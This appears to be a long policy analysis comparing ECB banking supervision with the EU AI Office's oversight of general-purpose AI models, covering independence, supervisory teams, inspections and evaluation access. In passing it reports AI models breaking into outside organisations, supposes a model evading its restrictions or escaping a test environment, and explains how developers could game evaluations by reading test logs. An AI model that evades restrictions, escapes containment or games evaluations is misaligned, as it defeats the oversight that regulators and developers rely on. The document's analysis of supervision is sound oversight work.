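The Commission's general staff rules address the same problem. Former officials must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and senior officials normally may not lobby their old colleagues for the first 12 months. The temptation to leave for industry is probably greater in AI, since the leading developers can pay far more than the Commission does.

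Bion reported in *von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* that all Commission managers, down to heads of unit, must now disclose their meetings with lobbyists. According to Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, this added about 1,100 people to the roughly 400 already covered. The rule applies to managers in the AI Office but not to the technical staff below them, who may well talk to developers more often.

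Banks pay for ECB supervision through annual fees, and the ECB decides for itself how much money and staff that supervision needs. The EU budget pays for the AI Office, which can reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. The Office has had a legal right to "adequate resources" since the 2026 amendments, but the amount still depends on the Commission and the EU's budget negotiations. In a college, each authority pays for its own work.

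### Who holds the supervisors to account?

Independence makes it more important that others can question a supervisor's work. The ECB must send an annual report on supervision to Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the Eurogroup, the forum of euro-area finance ministers. The chair of the Supervisory Board presents the report in public and must attend hearings when Parliament asks. The chair can also discuss confidential matters privately with the leaders of the responsible parliamentary committee. National parliaments can send written questions or invite a board member to discuss banks in their country.

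Parliament can't dismiss the chair of the SSM's Supervisory Board for making bad decisions, but it can dismiss the entire Commission with a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. It is unlikely to do so over the AI Office's handling of one model. For everyday oversight, Parliament can question the commissioner in charge. The SSM regulation requires the Supervisory Board's chair to present an annual report and attend hearings, but the AI Act doesn't require either of the AI Office's head.

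A bank that disagrees with an ECB decision can first go to the ECB's Administrative Board of Review, which consists of five outside experts. The bank has one month to apply. The experts check whether the decision complies with the SSM regulation and give an opinion within two months. The opinion isn't binding, but the Supervisory Board then has to reconsider the case and propose a new decision, which can be identical to the old one. The bank normally has to obey the original decision in the meantime, but the process is quicker than going to court. The AI Act has no equivalent review for AI developers.

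Even an independent supervisor has to give reasons that hold up in court, because banks and developers can both ask the EU courts to annul a decision. The courts sometimes rule against the supervisor. In July 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the ECB's refusals to let six French banks leave certain sums out of their leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets. The sums were the part of certain savings deposits that French law required the banks to pass to a state institution.

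The European Court of Auditors has more access to the Commission than to the ECB. It can examine all of the Commission's income and expenditure, but only the "operational efficiency" of the ECB's management. In 2016 the auditors complained that the ECB had not given them all the documents they needed to assess its bank supervision. The two institutions agreed on an information-sharing arrangement in 2019.

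### Why isn't the AI Office a separate agency?

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an AI Office that would have been an independent EU body with its own legal personality. It would mostly have advised and coordinated national authorities, which would have enforced the rules. The final office is less independent but has much stronger powers over models. The Conservative's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office Is Established* (2024) described it as a scaled-down version of a plan to centralise the application of all AI rules, which is right about its independence but wrong about its powers.

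The AI Office's degree of autonomy was still under discussion shortly before its launch, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, which cited a draft that the news site Euractiv had obtained.

In the preamble to the final Act (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024), the legislators said the Commission should supervise models to make the best use of centralised expertise and "synergies at Union level". This is a good reason to prefer one EU supervisor to 27 national ones, but not a reason to prefer the Commission to an EU agency.

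The usual legal objection to a powerful agency is the *Meroni doctrine*, which comes from a 1958 Court of Justice judgment. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let outside bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal for steelmakers, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged it. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not wide discretion to make economic policy. Delegating such discretion would take policymaking away from those the treaties made responsible for it.

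In January 2014, in case C-270/12, the Court of Justice relaxed the limits on the powers the EU can give its agencies. The EU had allowed its securities markets agency, ESMA, to ban short selling in an emergency. Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom argued that the power to ban it gave ESMA too much discretion, but the Court disagreed.

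The Court disagreed and held that the power was lawful because it was limited and courts could review the bans. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or financial stability had effects across borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its bans were temporary. The Court also accepted Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on the single market, as a legal basis. The AI Act relies mainly on the same article.

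After this judgment, an independent AI agency could probably demand documents and evaluate models. It could perhaps also take a model off the market, but legislators would have to set tighter conditions for that than the AI Act's current "necessary and appropriate" test.

The limits on delegating powers in *Meroni* and the ESMA case were not a problem for the ECB, because it is an EU institution and Article 127(6) TFEU provides a treaty basis for its supervisory role. The treaties don't provide for an AI supervisor, so a new body would have to respect those limits.

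Time may have mattered as much as the law in the choice to put the AI Office inside the Commission. The EU created an independent Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2024, also under Article 114, but it will not start supervising selected financial firms directly until 2028. The Commission could set up the AI Office much faster, by its own decision.

### Should politicians control AI supervision?

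The case for political control is that supervising AI involves choices that experts can't settle. Taking a widely used model off the market might prevent a disaster, but it would also disrupt thousands of businesses and perhaps start a trade war. Someone Parliament can dismiss should arguably make that choice. Jean-Claude Juncker took a similar view of the Commission as a whole when he became its president in 2014 and promised to lead a "political Commission".

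Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's finance minister, drew the opposite conclusion. In 2015 he suggested moving some of the Commission's enforcement work, such as competition cases, to independent authorities, because a more political Commission might no longer apply the law neutrally. The Council of the European Union had already accepted this kind of argument for banks. It wanted ECB supervision to be free from "undue political influence" and industry interference.

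The argument for independence is strongest when the benefits of leniency come quickly and the harm comes later. A government that protects a reckless bank gets more lending this year, and the bank may fail after the next election. The same could happen with an AI model that creates jobs now and helps someone carry out a cyberattack two years later.

AI supervisors have to use more judgment than bank supervisors. Legislators have set the minimum capital a bank must hold, but no law sets a maximum acceptable probability that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. An independent AI agency would have to set more of these limits itself, so political control is easier to defend for AI than for banks.

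The Commission already faces considerable outside pressure over its digital enforcement. In February 2025 US President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules affected American companies. That September the Commission reportedly postponed a fine on Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December 2025 the US government imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, because of his role in EU rules for online platforms. Breton had also signed the decision creating the AI Office.

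Similar concerns have affected the AI Act, though none of these disputes was about it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* article, which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The commissioners were also undecided about whether to toughen AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting alone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, promised to keep enforcing EU rules despite US opposition to international AI regulation.

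The AI Office also faces pressure to enforce the Act more strictly. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained after the hacking incidents of summer 2026 that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

The Google case is the most useful evidence of how independent the Commission is. The Commission fined Google despite Trump's tariff threats, but Šefčovič, a commissioner with no responsibility for competition law, was apparently able to delay the fine. If an independent agency had made the decision, Trump could still have threatened tariffs, but Šefčovič would have had no formal say. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which Constantin covered in October 2026, expose the AI Office to the same kind of pressure because both companies are American.

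## Who follows a single firm from day to day?

Every significant bank has a team of supervisors that follows it all year, even when nothing is wrong. The AI Act doesn't require anything similar for AI developers. The AI Office reads the reports developers send in, talks to them and, since August 2026, has been able to make them answer questions.

### Who is in a joint supervisory team?

The ECB's 2014 SSM Framework Regulation, reprinted in its *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, sets out the SSM's working rules. Article 3 requires a joint supervisory team (JST) for each significant bank or banking group, with members from both the ECB and the national supervisors. If a bank had its parent company in Madrid and a subsidiary in Lisbon, Spanish and Portuguese supervisors would work alongside ECB staff. A team's size depends on the bank's size, business and risks, according to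 the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams* page.

An ECB employee called the coordinator leads the team for three to five years. The coordinator generally comes from a different country than the bank. This probably makes it easier to be strict, since a Finn supervising a Spanish bank is unlikely to want a job at the Spanish central bank afterwards.

A national supervisor that sends more than one person must name one of them as sub-coordinator. Each sub-coordinator looks after a particular subject or region, such as credit risk or the bank's business in Portugal. In larger teams, the coordinator and sub-coordinators form a "core JST" that divides up the work.

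The chain of command is a bit awkward because team members must follow the coordinator's instructions on team business, but the national members still work for their own authorities and keep their duties there. They can also belong to more than one team. For example, the coordinator could tell a Portuguese loan specialist which of the Spanish bank's loans to look at, but couldn't tell her to drop her work for a second team or stop helping to supervise small banks in Lisbon.

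Sub-coordinators can instruct colleagues from their own national supervisor, as long as they don't contradict the coordinator's instructions. The national supervisors choose which staff join the teams. The ECB can require them to change their choices, but it has to agree with them on how much of their staff's time goes to the teams.

Coordinators and members rotate regularly, because someone who has dealt with the same bank's managers for ten years may start to see things their way, or may hesitate to admit having missed a problem years earlier. But each new coordinator must learn the workings of a very complicated company from managers who know it far better.

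The team can propose big decisions but not take them. It proposes a programme of examinations for its bank, including on-site inspections, and carries out the version that the ECB approves. If it wants the bank to hold more capital, its proposal has to pass through the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council. ECB managers can decide some routine matters under delegated powers, which is much faster.

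Between decisions, the coordinator keeps meeting with people at the bank, from specialists to board members. In these meetings, the team can notice trouble early and explain its reasons for conclusions the bank dislikes.

### A year in the life of a team

Most of the team's year revolves around the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, or SREP. This is the annual review in which the team judges how risky the bank is and how well it handles its risks. The review has four parts:

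- the business model, meaning whether the bank can keep making money without taking excessive risks
- governance and risk management, meaning whether the board and the control departments know what the rest of the bank is doing
- risks to capital, such as bad loans, trading losses and IT failures
- risks to liquidity and funding, meaning whether the bank could still pay out if depositors and lenders started to withdraw their money

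The team scores each part from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) and then gives the bank an overall score. The scores are partly mechanical. In the method the ECB published during the SSM's early years, a formula used the bank's data to produce a preliminary score for risks to capital and liquidity. The team could then improve the score by one notch or worsen it by two. It makes sense to allow more room to worsen the score, because a formula can easily miss a risk that has not yet shown up in the data.

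In a traditional cycle, the team starts with figures from the end of December and the bank's own assessment of how much capital and liquidity it needs. Over the following months it scores the bank, while other ECB staff compare the results across banks so that no team is much more lenient than another. In the autumn the bank receives a draft decision and can object to it. The final decision normally comes by the end of the year and sets the bank's requirements for the following year.

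Meanwhile, the bank sends new data every quarter, inspectors finish their reports, and the team checks whether managers have fixed the problems it found last year. If a large borrower goes bankrupt in May, the team doesn't have to wait for the next review to ask how much the bank had lent to it.

By the early 2020s the review had become slow and heavy. In 2023 outside experts consulted by the ECB recommended giving supervisors more room for judgment and relying less on extra capital as the answer to every weakness. In May 2024 the ECB announced a reform, to be phased in by 2026. Teams no longer have to examine every risk in the same depth each year and can spread the detailed work over several years. The reform also aimed to make decisions shorter and to use other measures sooner when a bank does not fix its problems. The danger is that a risk grows while the team puts off examining it.

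### What the result means for a bank

Through the review, the ECB can set a binding capital requirement for an individual bank on top of the general minimum. If a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the ECB sets this requirement at 2.25%, the bank needs another €2.25 billion of capital.

EU law also requires at least three quarters of the extra amount to be "Tier 1" capital, which can absorb losses while the bank is still operating. At least three quarters of that Tier 1 capital must be common equity, the highest-quality kind, which consists mostly of shareholders' money and retained profits. Common equity must therefore make up at least 56.25% of the extra amount.

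| Part of the extra requirement | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity, at least | 56.25% | €1.27 billion |
| Other Tier 1 capital, such as bonds that turn into shares in a crisis, for the rest of the Tier 1 share | 18.75% | €0.42 billion |
| Tier 2 capital, mostly long-term debt that absorbs losses if the bank fails, at most | 25% | €0.56 billion |
| Total | 100% | €2.25 billion |

The general minimum is 8%, so this bank needs 10.25% in total, or €10.25 billion, before the buffers that all banks must add. If next year's review goes badly and the specific requirement rises to 2.5%, a bank with exactly €10.25 billion would need another €250 million. If it couldn't find the money, it would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets to about €97.6 billion, because €10.25 billion is 10.5% of that amount.

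This gives the team some leverage in ordinary conversations, because a bank that ignores a complaint about its risk controls may get a worse assessment in the next review.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors examined the new system in a 2016 report, *Single Supervisory Mechanism – Good start but further improvements needed*. The auditors praised the ECB for setting up a complicated structure quickly but had serious complaints about staffing. The ECB had not based its original estimate of how many people it needed on a detailed analysis, and there were signs that the teams were too small. It also depended heavily on national supervisors for staff and had too little control over the teams' composition and skills.

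These complaints follow fairly directly from the Framework Regulation. A coordinator is responsible for a team but does not hire most of its national members or decide on their careers. A national supervisor that is short of staff will be tempted to keep its best people for its own work.

In *EU supervision of banks' credit risk* (2023), the auditors examined what supervisors did with their own findings. They found that the ECB had stepped up its work on bad loans but did not raise capital requirements in proportion when a bank's risks were higher. The ECB also did not escalate firmly enough when a bank's weaknesses in managing credit risk persisted for years.

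The second report is more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the model. Understaffing has an obvious, though expensive, remedy. But the 2023 problem arose after the teams had already found the weaknesses, so following a bank closely is not enough unless someone is willing to act on what the teams find.

### How the AI Office follows a provider

The closest thing to a regular review in AI is a document the developer writes about itself. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has a safety and security chapter for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter must write a framework describing how it handles severe risks in general. It must also send the AI Office a *model report* on each of its models with systemic risk, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

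The model report describes the model, the risks the company looked for and the tests it ran, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Providers that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that they meet them.

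In theory, a model report could give the AI Office as much information as a bank's self-assessment gives a JST. But the JST also has years of standardised data from the bank and its competitors, and it gives the bank a score. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to score anyone, and developers do not all test for the same dangers in the same way, so "acceptable risk" might mean quite different things in two model reports.

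*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

The office's second channel is conversation with providers. Before the Commission could enforce the rules, the office planned to work closely with them, especially those that followed the code, according to EUbusiness. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes this period as very cooperative. The office can also open a more formal structured dialogue before it sends a request for information.

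How much the office learned this way seems to have depended on the company. In May 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities. Sharecast News (2026) reported that talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were at an earlier stage, after four or five meetings. A JST would not normally depend on such offers, because banks have to report to it.

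The third channel is the formal request for information, which the company has to answer. The request must state what information the office wants, why and by when. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

Outsiders can also alert the office. Mätzler notes that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. The ECB must also run a channel for reporting breaches by banks or national supervisors.

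Neither the AI Act nor the Commission decision that created the AI Office provides for an equivalent of the JST, with a permanent team for each provider. When the Commission presented the office's structure in 2024, it divided the staff by subject, with one unit for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance. Officials may well specialise in particular companies informally, but no rule sets who they are, how long they stay or what they have to check each year. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people.

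A permanent team would be useful mainly because it could ask questions before anything goes wrong. A JST that has followed a bank for several years should already know how the bank separates its test systems from its live ones. The AI Office had to ask AI developers similar questions after their models had broken into other organisations.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at three outside organisations at the end of the month. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to Commission officials in a report on Euronext. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

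The AI Office could not have done much more at the time, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August. It first used them about three weeks later. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way their models are used after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

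These first requests covered much more than the two incidents. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to an October Euronews report that Constantin summarised. In an interview that month, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from both. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that several Chinese companies had received binding requests too.

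By late November the Commission had asked the two American companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question is about the future, and a JST might raise a question like it at a routine meeting.

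In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This was an investigation in the everyday sense, and much of the press had been calling it one since October, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. The rules for opening and closing such proceedings, which can end in a fine, only entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

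The Commission might have trouble fining the companies over the incidents. Apart from the dispute over the Act's exclusions for research and testing, the incidents took place before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The companies' duties already applied to newer models by then, so the Commission could argue that it is only enforcing an existing obligation late. The companies could reply that it is using a power it did not have at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found weaknesses that continued after 2 August, which may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed.

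### When did the first requests go out?

The best available date for the Commission's first information requests to AI companies is Monday 24 August 2026, the exact date Mätzler gives. That Wednesday, Euractiv reported that the Commission had used its powers for the first time "this week", and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) covered the same requests.

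Two later dates also appear in the press. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions one of them, 1 September, which is when the Commission announced the requests it had already sent.

Stanciuc writes that the Commission sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October and that they concerned the breaches. This probably refers to a separate round of questions about the incidents. Virkkunen had told Euractiv in August that the safety requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in very close dialogue with some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those it left out at first. But she said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which seems to include both. The public record doesn't show which of the two companies, if either, received a request in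 August.

The uncertainty matters a little for judging the AI Office's speed. If both companies got formal questions in August, the office moved within about a month of the disclosures. If the questions only came in October, it took more than two months, although it was talking to the companies in the meantime.

### ABANCA's late report

In February 2019 malware hit the systems of ABANCA, a Spanish bank under direct ECB supervision. Banks had to report significant cyber incidents to the ECB within two hours. The ECB later fined ABANCA €3.145 million for missing that deadline.

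The ECB fined the bank for reporting the incident late. Being hacked is not an offence, and the ECB did not have to show that the bank's security was bad or that the delay had caused any damage. It only had to establish that the incident was serious enough to report, when the two-hour period began and when the report arrived. The deadline is short because an attack on one bank may be about to reach others, and the ECB can warn them only if it knows about the attack.

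The AI Act is vaguer about deadlines, requiring providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. They must send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the code is voluntary, so missing a deadline does not automatically break the Act. The Commission would still have to argue that the delay was "undue".

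Late reporting doesn't seem to be the main problem in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, since both companies told the Commission before the public knew. Under the code, it would matter more how soon they reported the breaches after discovering them, but the Commission officials did not say how long that took. The Commission's questions are mostly about whether the companies had assessed and contained the risks properly, which is much harder to prove than a missed deadline. A JST would face the same difficulty with a bank's risk controls, but it could respond to a weak answer with a worse score and a request for more capital, whereas the AI Office has to build a case.

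## Can supervisors enter the premises or work inside the firm?

The ECB can send inspectors into a bank for weeks at a time, sometimes without warning. Since late July 2026 the AI Office has had a similar power over the AI systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT, though only at premises in the EU. When the Office investigates a general-purpose model, it has no express power to enter a building, but it can demand access to the model. It can learn more about the model's dangers from that access than from a visit, but much less about the company.

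### How an ECB inspection works

A joint supervisory team (JST) relies mainly on what its bank reports, and one purpose of an inspection is to check whether those reports are accurate. Article 12 of the SSM regulation lets the ECB inspect the premises of banks, their holding companies and the firms to which they outsource work. Inspectors can examine and copy records, require staff to explain them, and interview outsiders who agree to it.

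According to the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), a *head of mission* leads each inspection. The ECB appoints this person from its own staff or from a national supervisor. The head of mission is solely responsible for carrying out the inspection and alone signs the report. Members of the bank's joint supervisory team (JST) can join the inspection but not lead it. This separation is useful because an inspection may reveal something the JST should have noticed earlier.

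Suppose the ECB wants to know whether a bank is underestimating its losses on property loans. The inspection would have eight steps:

1. The ECB decides on the subject and purpose of the inspection and notifies the bank, usually a few weeks ahead and normally at least five working days before the start.
2. The head of mission asks for a first set of information, such as loan data and written procedures.
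3. The inspectors hold a kick-off meeting at the bank with the manager responsible for property lending.
4. They do the fieldwork, which includes interviewing staff, checking a sample of loan files and recalculating the bank's figures.
5. The head of mission sends the bank a draft report and discusses it at an exit meeting. The bank then has two weeks to comment in writing.
6. The head of mission signs the final report, which grades each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact).
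7. The JST coordinator takes over, sends the bank a draft follow-up letter and holds a closing meeting.
8. The bank draws up a plan for fixing the problems, and the JST checks that it does so.

During the fieldwork, the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant IT systems. They may also do a "walk-through", such as following one loan from application to approval to check whether the bank uses the process it described.

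The follow-up letter contains recommendations and isn't legally binding, so the ECB can send it without going through the Supervisory Board. To force the bank to act, the ECB needs a formal decision and must hear the bank first. Most ordinary inspections end with recommendations, while most investigations of a bank's internal models end with a decision.

The ECB can inspect a bank without advance notice if surprise is necessary for a proper inspection. According to the guide, it does this after an event or incident that needs immediate action. The ECB must still notify the national supervisor, whose staff have a right to take part. The ECB is revising the guide and expects to publish the new version by the end of 2026.

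### How often the inspectors come and how long they stay

The ECB launched 163 on-site inspections and 77 internal model investigations in 2025, according to its annual report. Together, that is a little over two for every banking group it directly supervises. Credit risk was the most common subject, with 40 inspections, followed by internal governance with 31 and IT risk with 22. In the IT inspections, the largest share of severe findings concerned cybersecurity, particularly how banks protected data and detected attacks.

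These inspections and investigations produced almost 63% of the new measures the ECB asked banks to take that year. This doesn't quite prove that visits find more than desk work, because inspection reports are meant to list shortcomings and the ECB tends to send inspectors where it already expects problems. But the JSTs probably couldn't have found most of these problems from the banks' own reports.

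Inspectors typically spend 4 to 16 weeks on site, according to *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026). The process from kick-off meeting to final report took 33 weeks on average in 2025, and the ECB has since cut this to 29. One change is that JST members join investigations more often, which makes the follow-up quicker but also brings the two teams closer together.

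Even 29 weeks would be slow for AI, since developers that follow the code of practice normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every 26 weeks. An inspector working at the ECB's average speed could therefore deliver a final report on a model after the developer had updated its own report.

The ECB has faced a similar problem with banks' internal models, which also change often. It used to investigate on site whenever a bank made a material change to one. Under reforms announced in March 2026, banks can start using a changed credit-risk model shortly after they submit a complete application, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026). The new approach applies from 1 October. If the new model would let a bank hold less capital, the ECB caps that benefit until it has assessed the model on site, according to Zawya's *ECB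 to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes*. Making banks wait for most of the benefit seems a sensible compromise, but the AI Office has no comparable benefit to withhold.

### Resident examiners at large US banks

ECB inspectors leave when their mission ends, and JST members sometimes spend several days at a bank to look into a particular topic. Neither group works at a bank permanently, although some American supervisors did.

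The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. According to an older edition of its handbook, it assigned examiners to work full-time at the largest banks because their operations were so vast. These *resident examiners* were supposed to gain an insider's view of the bank's daily work instead of relying almost entirely on written reports and an examination every year or two, according to Banking Exchange's *Beneath the resident examiner shift*. Even at the time, some experienced bankers and examiners worried that friendships between the two groups would affect the examiners' judgment.

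These worries returned after 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office in the "London Whale" affair. The OCC, which had resident examiners at the bank, then asked a group of current and former supervisors from countries including Australia and Canada to review its work. The group recommended taking the resident examiners out of the largest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*.

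The OCC later announced that it would keep fewer examiners on site at big banks and move some of its best experts to industry-wide risk reviews. The OCC's large-bank programme had about 620 examiners, according to Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*.

The London Whale case shows that resident examiners can miss a huge loss. But it is weaker evidence against using them than it seems, because nobody publishes a list of the losses that examiners prevented by asking informal questions. There is still a risk that examiners grow too close to the firm, which is why JST members rotate.

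A supervisor can also assign a permanent team to a bank without basing it there permanently. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) provides for a dedicated team for each of the largest firms the Fed supervises, much like the JSTs.

### Entering an AI company's offices

The AI Office can inspect companies under Article 75a(4) of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added. This power covers only the AI systems for which the office is responsible. Its officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They can also inspect remotely.

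Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes systems that could foreseeably be misused this way if their providers haven't taken reasonable precautions. Suppose a company in Paris has built an image generator on its own model and assures the AI Office that its filters work. Its officials could go to the company's office, copy victims' complaints and ask the engineers when they first learned of the problem. They could also seal the records room overnight so nobody could remove anything.

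The AI Office must tell the national market surveillance authority before it inspects, but it doesn't have to warn the company. Article 75a(4) builds on the EU's general law on product checks, which allows unannounced inspections. The office can also inspect before it opens a formal investigation. If a company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. A Council of the EU working paper compares this help to the arrangements in competition law, where the Commission has carried out surprise inspections for decades.

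On paper, the AI Office's inspection powers are slightly stronger than the ECB's. AI Office officials can seal rooms themselves, whereas the SSM Regulation provides for sealing only as part of the help a national authority gives when someone opposes an inspection. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to let its inspectors in or gives them incomplete answers.

### What can a national judge check?

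In some countries, officials need a judge's permission to enter business premises. Under Article 13 of the SSM regulation and Article 75a(4) of the AI Act, which use almost the same words, the judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the supervisor suspects a breach and how serious it would be, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the supervisor's file. Only the EU courts can rule on whether the inspection decision was lawful.

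The two provisions differ slightly. Article 13 also requires the judge to check that the ECB's decision is authentic. Article 75a(4) does not require this check, but it requires the judge to act promptly and lets the AI Office ask for permission as a precaution. Officials who expect a company to refuse them entry could therefore get the judge's permission before they arrive.

Neither supervisor needs to suspect a breach before it inspects, so the question about suspected breaches is a bit awkward for both. The ECB can answer that its inspection programme covers every large bank's lending from time to time. The AI Office has no such programme, so a judge might reasonably wonder why it had picked this company.

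The article *Multi-level administration, inspections and fundamental rights* argues that court control over inspections by EU bodies, including the ECB, does not meet all the standards of the European Court of Human Rights. The judge who hears the case before the search can't look at the evidence, and the court that can review the decision properly may not rule until long after the officials have copied everything. Article 75a(4) adopts this arrangement, so the same criticism would apply to the AI Office.

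The Commission is also preparing procedural rules for cases about AI systems. The draft deals mainly with cases already under way, including how a company can see the file and how long the Commission has to impose a penalty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, broadly supported the rules on both points in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (November 2026). But it wanted stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information, and equal treatment of the parties on time limits.

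The first request matters for inspections because the AI Office may need a tip to know which office to visit and what to look for. If a former employee supplied the tip, the company might be able to identify them from the documents in the file. But companies need to see the evidence against them, so the Commission can't keep every informant's documents secret.

### Access to the model

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, don't mention entering premises. An argument that the power to evaluate a model includes a right to visit the place where it runs would probably fail. In its 1989 *Hoechst* judgment, on a surprise inspection of a German chemical company, the Court of Justice said that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in anyone's private activities, including a company's. The legislators also wrote an inspection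 power into Article 75a, but didn't write one for models.

What the Commission can demand is access to the model. Article 2 of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation on model evaluations lists several kinds:

- use of the model through an API or the company's internal tools
- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it

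The AI Office's access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees, which goes further than the read-only access ECB inspectors have to a bank's computers. The AI Office, or experts working for it, can also run its own tests, whereas ECB inspectors who want to test a bank's internal model ask the bank to run the tests.

With access to the model's weights, evaluators could retrain a copy to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. They could also alter the model's internal state during a conversation to see whether its answers change. Neither test is possible through the public chatbot, even from inside the developer's office.

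The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the access, which matters because some dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a model tries to get around its restrictions once in every 10,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* tasks is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

Evaluators need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That would take around three weeks at one task a minute, but five hours at 100 a minute. A developer could make an evaluation nearly useless without refusing anything, by providing a very slow connection. The regulation therefore also forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

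### Why would the Commission switch off the logs?

Under Article 2(3), the Commission can require the developer to disable logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in the logs and train the model to answer them safely without fixing the underlying problem.

But switching off logs makes it harder for developers to detect intruders, including anyone trying to steal the model's weights. It also makes it harder for them to check the Commission's account of what the model did. The regulation limits the power to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, so the Commission and the developer might agree to keep security logs that don't record the content of the tests. However, the regulation doesn't explicitly provide for this.

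### What a visit would add

The AI Office can use access to a model to learn what the model can do, but not necessarily what people at the company knew or did. If a model escaped from its test environment, evaluators with enough access could try to reproduce the escape, but they couldn't tell from the weights whether an engineer had warned about the weakness a month earlier or whether the person on duty had ignored an alarm.

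The AI Office can request emails and incident reports in writing, but the company's lawyers then decide which documents answer the request and have time to prepare every explanation. Inspectors on the premises can choose their own sample and ask an engineer about it on the spot. They may also find a document they wouldn't have known to request.

Model access is clearly the better tool for answering questions such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. An ECB-style inspection would be better for checking, for example, whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but the AI Office can't carry one out when it investigates a model.

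### A laboratory in California and a sales office in Dublin

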